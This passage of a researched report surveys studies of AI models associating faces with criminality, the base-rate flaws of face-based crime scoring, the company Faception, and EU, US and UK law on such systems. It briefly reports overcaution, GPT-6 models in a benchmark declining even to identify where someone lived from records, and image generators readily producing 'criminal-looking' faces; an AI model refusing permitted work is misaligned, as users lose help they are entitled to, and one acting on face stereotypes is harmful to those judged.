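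The form of the question probably explains most of the difference between Lehr and colleagues' results and these, although the model versions, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, also differ. A model can associate some faces with crime and still answer "cannot tell" when that option is listed. The two-face experiments test for the association, while *FairLens* tests whether a model acts on it when it can decline to judge.

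In a task closer to a real decision, *Judging by Appearances?* (Basu, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models that accept images predict bail decisions. The models did badly for many demographic groups and wrongly denied bail with very high confidence. The researchers' interventions improved the models substantially, but the original result shows that a model's confidence does not indicate that it had good evidence.

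### Faces, race and clothes

Two other benchmarks from 2026 changed one thing about a picture at a time. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) started with real photographs of people at work and edited only the face, making ten versions of each that differed in apparent race and sex. When shown two versions, models tended to choose women when asked which person the user would feel more comfortable approaching, and men when asked who earned more.

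A preference for approaching women is harder to condemn than one based on a trustworthy-looking mouth, since men do commit more violence. But it still judges a person by their group, without any information about that person's conduct. The researchers told the models to pick one of two people and asked each question twice, with the pictures swapped. They dropped 19.2 per cent of the comparisons, mostly because a model refused to answer.

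In *StylisticBias*, Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026) generated 500 artificial faces and made about 50 versions of each, changing features such as glasses, tattoos, hairstyle and clothes. Six models with publicly available weights chose between pairs of words, such as "honest" and "fraudulent". About 15 of the features accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the total shift in the models' answers, and clothing style had the largest effect. Judgements of wealth and style changed most, while those of honesty and other interpersonal qualities were comparatively stable.

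The original pictures showed only the head and shoulders, while those with different clothes showed the whole body, so some of the shift may come from showing more of the person rather than from the clothes. If the result holds, clothes may affect a chatbot's judgement of an ordinary photograph more than any feature that nineteenth-century anthropologists measured.

### Making a face look as if it has a criminal record

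An image generator makes or edits pictures from written instructions, so researchers can ask it to draw a stereotype instead of recognising one. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) gave artificial faces to one generator from OpenAI and one from Google, and asked each to make the person look Hispanic, Asian, Black or White, either "with a criminal record" or "without a criminal record". A second version of the request described a character in a thriller who turns out at the end to be innocent or to have a record.

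The generators complied with over 97 per cent of the requests. A criminal record is not visible, so a generator could have refused, or made the same changes whether or not the request mentioned a record. Datta and colleagues tested for a difference by training a classifier to tell the "criminal" pictures from the "innocent" ones. As a control, they also trained it to tell apart two halves of each set, where it should do no better than guessing.

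| Generator | Request | "Criminal" or "innocent" | Two halves of the same set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Criminal record | 77% | 43–46% |
| Google | Thriller character | 71% | 48–52% |
| OpenAI | Criminal record | 86% | 47–51% |
| OpenAI | Thriller character | 87% | 45–49% |

The results in the third column have margins of error of about 10 to 12 percentage points, so the differences between the generators are uncertain, but all four results are clearly above 50 per cent. Datta and colleagues also tested requests about race and sexual orientation, which Qwen, a Chinese model that anyone can download, never refused. Qwen's "criminal" and "innocent" pictures were much harder to tell apart, at 54 and 61 per cent.

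With an earlier version of the request, the classifier was 97 per cent accurate on pictures from OpenAI's generator. Datta and colleagues found that the generator had added mugshot backgrounds and police placards to the "criminal" pictures, so the classifier could succeed just by recognising a mugshot, as programs trained on police photographs can. They then told the generators not to add text, signs or placards and not to imitate a booking photo, and the accuracy fell to 86 per cent.

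Refusals may also have inflated the 97 per cent. Under the earlier request, OpenAI's generator refused 79.3 per cent of attempts to make someone look Black with a criminal record, and 17.3 per cent of attempts to make someone look Black without one. For every 100 attempts of each kind, about 21 "criminal" and 83 "innocent" pictures of Black people would remain. Unless the researchers rebalanced the sets, this safeguard against a racist stereotype would have left most Black faces labelled "innocent", and a classifier that merely recognised a Black face could choose that label and be right 80 per cent of the time. The revised requests largely avoid this problem because the generators refused few of them.

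It is unclear what still distinguishes the pictures once the props are removed. In their experiments on sexual orientation, Datta and colleagues cropped the pictures to the face and found that accuracy stayed at about 85 per cent. It fell to 72 per cent for pictures without unusually open or closed mouths, so expression explained part of the difference. They report no such checks for the "criminal" pictures, which may differ in scowls, stubble or lighting. The study does not show that the generators changed facial structure, such as the width of the cheekbones.

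### Letting the model choose the face

The faces that Lehr and colleagues used were built from human ratings, so they can show whether a model agrees with people but not whether it has a stereotype of its own. *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) lets the model's choices determine which faces it is given. Its image generator has ten controls, each of which changes one recognisable aspect of a face. The model is given two faces that differ on one control and chooses the one that better fits a word such as "criminal" or "trustworthy". The chosen face becomes the starting point for the next comparison, which changes a different control.

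The method assumes that the model has a hidden score for how well each face fits the word, and that its choices are partly random. If faces A and B have scores *a* and *b*, then:

chance of choosing B over A = eᵇ ÷ (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Under this rule, the long-run time the process spends at each face is proportional to e raised to the power of the face's score. If the model chooses face A over face B two times out of three, the process will spend twice as long at A as at B. The faces where it spends the most time are the ones the model most associates with "criminal".

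Cherep and colleagues ran the process ten times for each word, with 2,000 comparisons per run, on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL. Across all subjects, which also included art and everyday objects, they found familiar stereotypes and unexpected associations that did not appear when they questioned the models directly.

The assumption about randomness may not hold. GPT-5 chose the expected face in all of Lehr and colleagues' competence trials with the widest gap. If a model almost always prefers the face that fits slightly better, the process will settle on an extreme face and make a weak association look strong. The researchers also selected the ten controls by hand, so a stereotype that depended on some other feature would not show up.

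### Refusals and the rules behind them

Developers set rules for what customers may do with a model and also train the model to refuse certain requests. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025, for example, forbid customers from predicting someone's risk of offending solely from personal traits or profiling. The company can close an account for breaking this rule, but the rule does not stop the model from answering. Whether the model refuses depends on its training, which the experiments suggest covers some subjects much better than others.

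Datta and colleagues showed Google's and OpenAI's models a single photograph and asked whether the person was gay or straight. Both models consistently refused to answer, typically on the ground that nobody can tell from appearance. They also refused over 90 per cent of the time when asked which of two people was more likely to be gay. But Google's image generator agreed to almost every request to make a face "look gay" or "look straight", and OpenAI's agreed to between 70 and 83 per cent, depending on the collection of faces. A model that had learned the general principle that faces do not reveal such things would have refused both kinds of request.

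GPT-4o's answers about serial killers fit the same pattern. Lehr and colleagues argue that developers have concentrated on well-known biases, such as those about race and sex, and that their safeguards do not cover face shape. This is plausible, although GPT-4o did refuse some questions about crime in their trial run.

Refusals can also vary between attempts and between models. OpenAI's generator sometimes refused a request and then accepted it on another attempt. *VISTA* (2026), an audit that asked six models to describe people, found that two refused often and the other four hardly ever did.

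| Model | Asian | Black | Hispanic | Middle Eastern | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 64.7% | 54.4% | 60.5% | 49.1% | 58.3% |
| Qwen2-VL | 50.8% | 35.4% | 41.4% | 37.5% | 36.6% |
| The other four, highest rate | 1.8% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 1.2% | 2.2% |

Both cautious models refused most often when the person was Asian. This makes their answers harder to compare, because the people they described are not a random sample of those pictured.

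Results of this kind go out of date quickly. Datta and colleagues did most of their work between December 2025 and January 2026. In March 2026, the web version of Gemini still accepted requests to change a face according to race or sexual orientation, while the web version of ChatGPT refused them. An informal repeat of some of the original tests in August gave similar results. The researchers expect developers to correct publicised faults, but warn that a correction may hide an association without removing it.

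No published face experiment seems to cover the GPT-6 models that OpenAI released later in 2026. The nearest evidence comes from *Kierston &amp; KierstonBench* (2026), which tested language models as investigators in a simulation of Allentown, Pennsylvania, using written records instead of faces. No model identified the culprit in any of the five tasks that asked for a suspect. In the shooting cases, the GPT-6 models declined to name anyone, and every model that gave an answer lost marks. All the models had read the same instructions encouraging them to abstain, so the difference came from how they responded to those instructions.

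Each model attempted each kind of task only once. Caution made two of the GPT-6 models less useful, because they also declined to identify where someone lived, which most of the other models managed from the records. A model loses much less usefulness by declining to pick a criminal from two portraits, because the portraits contain no record of what either person did.

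## What happens when a face score is used: errors, products and law

Criminals made up 39 per cent of the men in Wu and Zhang's photographs. The share is far smaller in a real population, so a positive result from the same classifier would be more likely to be wrong.

### The base-rate calculation

In their reply to critics, Wu and Zhang calculated the chance that a man flagged by their neural network is a criminal. They assumed that the network detects 89 per cent of criminals and wrongly flags 7 per cent of other men. They also assumed that 0.36 per cent of men are criminals, their figure for the crime rate in China. For a million men, these assumptions give the following numbers.

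| | Offenders | Other men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3,204 | 69,748 | 72,952 |
| Not flagged | 396 | 926,652 | 927,048 |
| Total | 3,600 | 996,400 | 1,000,000 |

Only 4.4 per cent of the flagged men are offenders. The reason is the low base rate, which is the share of a population that has the property a test looks for. Seven per cent of a very large group is many more people than 89 per cent of a very small one. If *d* is the share of offenders detected, *f* the share of other men flagged and *b* the base rate, then:

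share of flagged men who are offenders = *db* ÷ (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The network classifies 93 per cent of the million men correctly, but a program that cleared everyone without looking at the photographs would be correct for 99.6 per cent.

Wu and Zhang hoped that this calculation, the "journey from 89% to 4.39%", would put many of their critics at ease. They complained that journalists had committed the base rate fallacy by concluding from the high success rate that a flagged man had a nine-in-ten chance of breaking the law. They also repeated that they strongly opposed any practical use of their method, partly because its accuracy fell far below any minimum standard.

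Their arithmetic is correct, but it also shows how much harm the program would do if someone used it. For every offender it flagged, it would put about 22 other men under suspicion. A flagged man would have a 4.4 per cent chance of being an offender, but that low figure would help him only if the officer who stopped him knew it.

Officers would need to check about 23 flagged men to find one offender, compared with 278 men chosen at random. A police chief might still find that attractive, but detectives normally have a witness or a fingerprint to start from. Doctors accept similar odds when they screen for rare diseases because a better test can soon clear most of the healthy people. There is no such test for being a criminal, and repeating the scan wouldn't help. *Hide your face?* (2016), a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog, points out that a face stays the same whether or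 not its owner has committed a crime. A program that wrongly flagged a man at one railway station would probably flag him at the next.

The program might also make more mistakes about some groups than others. The 7 per cent is an average, so the rate could be 10 per cent in one half of the population and 4 per cent in the other. The program would then flag 49,820 innocent men from the first half and 19,928 from the second.

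### Why the real figure could be lower

The 89 per cent figure is itself in doubt because the two groups of photographs came from different sources. If the network mainly recognised the source, it would flag offenders and other men equally often once every picture came from one source, and a flag would give no information about whether a man was an offender.

The 0.36 per cent figure is also uncertain, because a crime rate usually counts offences recorded in a year, while the network's label covered men with a conviction or wanted notice from any time. The table shows how different assumptions change the result for a million men.

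| Assumption | Offenders flagged | Other men flagged | Offenders as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Zhang's figures | 3,204 | 69,748 | 4.4% |
| The program is right about 59% of each group | 2,124 | 408,524 | 0.5% |
| The program flags 63% of everyone | 2,268 | 627,732 | 0.36% |
| Wu and Zhang's error rates, but 5% of men are offenders | 44,500 | 66,500 | 40% |
| Wu and Zhang's error rates, used to find ten terrorists | 9 | 69,999 | 0.01% |

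The 59 per cent in the second row is the accuracy with which political views could be predicted from Kosinski's expressionless portraits in an evenly divided sample. The 63 per cent in the third row is the share of research portraits that Bowyer and colleagues' imitation classifier labelled criminal. Even in the fourth row, which is the most favourable to the program, innocent men outnumber offenders among those flagged. At Wu and Zhang's own base rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 7 per cent to about 0.3 per cent for half of the flagged men to be offenders.

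### Faception

Faception, an Israeli start-up founded in 2014, has openly claimed it can do this kind of screening. Its software takes faces from live video, recordings or databases, turns each one into a set of numbers and scores it against classifiers for different types of person. Security Today's *Face Recognition Start-up Says It Can Identify Terrorists* (2016) reported that the company had built 15 classifiers and claimed 80 per cent accuracy for certain traits. The classifiers covered types such as terrorists, paedophiles and white-collar criminals, as well as extroverts, geniuses and great poker players.

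Techdirt's *Israeli Company Claims Its Software Can Look At Your Face* (2016) quotes the chief executive, Shai Gilboa, as explaining that personality is "determined by our DNA and reflected in our face". But two inherited traits need not share any genes, and terrorism also depends on politics and opportunity, which are not inherited.

Reports differ about who bought Faception's software. Computerworld's *Faception can allegedly tell if you're a terrorist* (2016) described the buyer as an unnamed homeland security agency. The Christian Science Monitor's *The ugliest side of facial recognition technology*, an opinion piece, described the buyer as a contractor for the US Department of Homeland Security. Either way, a contract is poor evidence that a product works, since governments sometimes buy bad technology.

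Faception offered little public evidence. The Washington Post described a demonstration at a poker tournament, where the company compared the faces of 50 amateurs with those of professional players and picked four likely winners, two of whom were among the three finalists. Random picks would do that well only about once in 70 attempts, so the result is interesting, but it comes from a single tournament and has no bearing on terrorism. To support the 80 per cent claim, the company would need to publish a test that states how many people it included, where their photographs came from and how the company decided who was a terrorist, but no such test seems to have appeared.

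The Christian Science Monitor calculated that a 20 per cent error rate would, at best, mean wrongly branding 20 people in every 100 as terrorists. That figure is about right if the software makes mistakes equally often with terrorists and with everyone else, but a stricter cut-off would lower it, while missing more terrorists. With ten terrorists among a million people and 80 per cent accuracy for both groups, the software would flag eight terrorists and 199,998 other people, so about one flagged person in 25,000 would be a terrorist.

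According to IAPP's *Faception tech can determine terrorists from just a face scan*, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos asked whether predicting from a face that someone was an axe murderer would be a reason to arrest them. A more accurate prediction wouldn't justify the arrest, because an arrest requires evidence about something the person has done.

Faception still appears to be in business. Startupim's *Faception · raw details*, an undated company directory entry, lists it as active and offering "predictive screening solutions" for public safety, smart cities and homeland security. The company's owner has claimed the entry, so it is evidence of what Faception offers, but not that anyone buys it.

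Few other organisations seem to have advertised a product that detects criminals by face. Harrisburg University presented its software as a tool for the police but withdrew the announcement. Personality scores are a related market, because a buyer could use a low score for honesty in much the same way as a high score for criminality. Around the time of Faception's publicity in 2016, a company called Mattersight planned to build personality profiles from faces on YouTube and Vine, according to IAPP.

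### How face scores differ from other police software

Faception's product is easy to confuse with face recognition because it can use the same cameras and run alongside face recognition software. Face recognition identifies a person by comparing their face with stored pictures. Gilboa suggested using recognition systems to look for known suspects and his software to look for people whom nobody yet suspected.

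Face recognition systems make serious mistakes, but a man they misidentify can show the police his passport or prove that he was elsewhere. He has no comparable way to disprove a claim that he has the face of a terrorist.

Other crime-prediction systems don't use faces. Place-based systems use records of past offences to estimate where crimes such as burglary are likely, so that the police can decide where to patrol. Record-based systems estimate a person's risk from information such as previous convictions. The Dutch probation service, for example, uses OxRec to predict violent reoffending. Both kinds can reproduce biased policing, because police attention leads to more recorded crime, which then draws more police attention. But they at least use information about offences, which a photograph of a face does not contain.

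### The European Union's ban

Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act is the most direct legal ban on predicting crime from faces, although it does not mention faces. It prohibits selling or using an AI system to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a criminal offence if the result is "based solely on" profiling or on assessing personality traits and characteristics. The ban has applied to both developers and users since 2 February 2025.

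Two days later, the European Commission issued guidelines, which Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* describes as non-binding. The table gives some examples from the Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*.

| System | The Commission's view |
|---|---|
| Predicts terrorism from age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status | Presumably banned |
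| Scores children's risk of offending partly by the risk scores of relatives and friends | Probably banned |
| Scores districts of a city for burglary or knife crime | Allowed, because it does not assess individuals |
| Scores a person partly by the crime rate where they live | Counts as assessing an individual, so the ban may apply |
| Helps an official assess a prisoner's past offences and behaviour before early release | Allowed, but high-risk |

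None of the Commission's examples for this ban involves a face, but a program like Faception's appears to fit the wording. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their behaviour or reliability. A photograph of an identifiable person is personal data, and a score for whether that person will commit terrorism is a prediction of behaviour.

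The ban is still narrow, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* emphasises. The word "solely" can exempt systems that also use other information. To prevent evasion, the Commission requires that information to be "real, substantial and meaningful". Adding a man's age and address to his face score would not be enough, since both are also personal characteristics.

The ban also explicitly exempts software that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already relies on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. The Commission's example is a planned armed robbery in which the police have found two suspects discussing the purchase of weapons online. Software could then help by combining location data with number-plate records. Read literally, the exception might also let a detective add a face score to such a case.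 The score would add no reliable evidence and might make the detective too confident, but the police would already have grounds for suspicion.

The Commission reads the ban as covering future offences and offences that may be in progress. Wu and Zhang's network sorted men by whether they already had a conviction or a wanted notice. A company selling a similar network could argue that it identifies past criminals and does not predict anything. That argument would be weak if the police used the network to decide whom to watch, because they would be treating the label as a sign of future risk.

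The ban has a larger gap for private companies. It covers them when they act for the police or have a legal duty to assess the risk of particular crimes, as banks do with money laundering. The Commission does not apply it to companies that profile customers to protect their own interests, if any link to crime is accidental and secondary. A shop that screened faces for "untrustworthy" customers might try to use this exemption, though data protection and discrimination law would still apply.

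The Act also exempts systems developed solely for scientific research. Another study like Wu and Zhang's would not break this ban, although the researchers would still need a lawful basis for using the photographs.

### Biometric categories

Article 5(1)(g) bans systems that use biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, sexual orientation, sex life or trade union membership. The Commission's examples include software that guesses users' sexual orientation or politics from photographs on a social media platform and then sends them targeted messages. A company could not legally use Kosinski's classifiers this way.

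Criminality and honesty are not on the list, so a program that sorts faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal" does not break this rule. The rule does prohibit programs that claim to infer religion from a face. The Commission includes systems that merely claim this ability, so regulators can ban them without first proving that physiognomy works.

The rule does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, so researchers can check whether a collection of faces represents different groups fairly. The Commission also permits sorting patient images by skin or eye colour when this helps with a diagnosis.

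Some biometric systems that the Act does not ban count as "high-risk", so their developers and users must meet requirements such as human oversight. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, these include emotion recognition and systems that infer sensitive or protected characteristics. *AI Act Update* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commission published draft guidelines on the high-risk category on 19 May 2026 and that these are not strictly binding either.

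### Amendments and enforcement in 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the European Union's AI Act in July 2026. It added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, but left the bans on crime prediction and biometric categorisation unchanged.

It also postponed the main duties on high-risk systems in areas such as policing and biometrics to 2 December 2027. Systems already in service by then need to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The police could therefore spend several years using a system that falls under the exception for existing suspicion before these duties apply to it.

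EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the Commission and national authorities began enforcement on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine for breaking the new bans is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). The same maximum applies to the older bans.

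The first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules, in October, concerned AI laboratories (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). No public case about crime prediction appears to have been brought by early December 2026, so nobody yet knows how a court would apply the word "solely" to a face score.

### American states and Britain

American biometric laws mostly regulate how companies collect face data, and place few limits on what companies may infer from it. The best-known, the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, requires a private company to tell people that it is collecting a scan of their face geometry and to get their written consent. People can sue for $1,000 if a company breaks the law negligently and $5,000 if it does so intentionally or recklessly. Texas also requires consent, but only the state's attorney general can enforce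 its law.

These laws would make it risky for a shop to scan its customers secretly. But if a job applicant signed the consent form, the Illinois Act would not stop an employer from scoring the applicant's face for honesty, even if the score was worthless. The Act also exempts state and local government agencies and contractors working for them, so it would not prevent a local police force from hiring a company like Faception.

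In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act covers face data only if the data can identify someone. The decision may have narrowed the law further, because a company could argue that the Act doesn't cover software that calculates a personality score from numbers that can't identify anyone.

In America, a judge could also exclude a face score as "junk science" under the rules of evidence. Stark and Hutson cite a 1997 Supreme Court case in which Justice John Paul Stevens gave an example of junk science that courts should exclude, a phrenologist's claim to prove from the shape of a defendant's skull that the defendant would be dangerous in future. Excluding the score would not protect someone whom the police watched or searched because of it, since the score might never reach a court.

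Britain had no equivalent of the EU's crime-prediction ban at the end of 2025. Police use of such software is governed by general laws on data protection, human rights and equality. In the *Bridges* case of 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, partly because the force had not done enough to check whether the software was biased. A force that bought software to score faces for criminality would have the same duty to investigate bias.

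The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, warned organisations in 2022 against using immature biometric technology to analyse emotions. The warning applies even more strongly to judging criminality from faces, because facial expressions at least change with how a person feels. In December 2025, the Home Office opened a consultation on a new legal framework for police use of facial recognition and similar technologies.

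### A ban on all "physiognomic AI"

Stark and Hutson want American lawmakers to go much further than consent rules. They define "physiognomic AI" as the use of software that takes people's physical or behavioural characteristics and infers, or ranks them by, their body composition, protected class status, perceived character, capabilities or future social outcomes. Protected class status means characteristics covered by discrimination law, such as race and sex. The definition covers criminality scores as well as software that rates job applicants, analyses emotions or matches people for dating.

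Stark and Hutson argue that society should reject physiognomic AI altogether as oppressive and unjust, and they propose three legal routes. Consumer protection law could classify it as unfair and deceptive, so regulators would not have to prove that each product had misled its buyers. Biometric privacy laws could prohibit it, even when people consent. Discrimination law could bar it from places open to the public, such as shops and hotels. They consider fairness, accountability and transparency procedures inadequate because these would regulate the practice without ending it.

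The consumer protection proposal suits Faception's claims well. Buyers will almost never meet a terrorist, so they cannot easily test whether a program detects one, and a company can keep advertising the program's accuracy without publishing any evidence. A general prohibition would also avoid long arguments about whether one product performed slightly better than another.

Stark and Hutson weaken their case for such a broad prohibition by describing these systems as no better at prediction than random number generators. Some programs predict political views or sexual orientation from photographs better than chance. A ban on those programs has to rest on privacy and the harm of using them, and these reasons would still apply if the programs became more accurate.

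The main practical objection is that the definition would cover useful tools. A program that estimates a patient's body fat from a photograph infers body composition from physical characteristics. A program that describes the people in a room to a blind user may infer their sex, which is a protected characteristic. Software that follows a paralysed person's eye movements to work out which controls they can use infers a capability. The models that estimate cancer survival from faces might also fall within the definition, depending on how a court read "capabilities" and "future social outcomes". Stark and Hutson discuss equity and accessibility as a possible counterargument, but a law using their definition would need explicit exceptions for such tools.

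An exception for all medical or accessibility products would be too easy to exploit. A company could describe a criminality score as a test for antisocial personality disorder and sell it to employers. Lawmakers could instead base the exception on how the software is used, so that a doctor could use it to treat a patient but an employer or police officer couldn't use the same result against that person. The EU avoids some of these problems by listing the inferences it bans, which doesn't affect most medical tools, but its list of biometric categories omits criminality and honesty.
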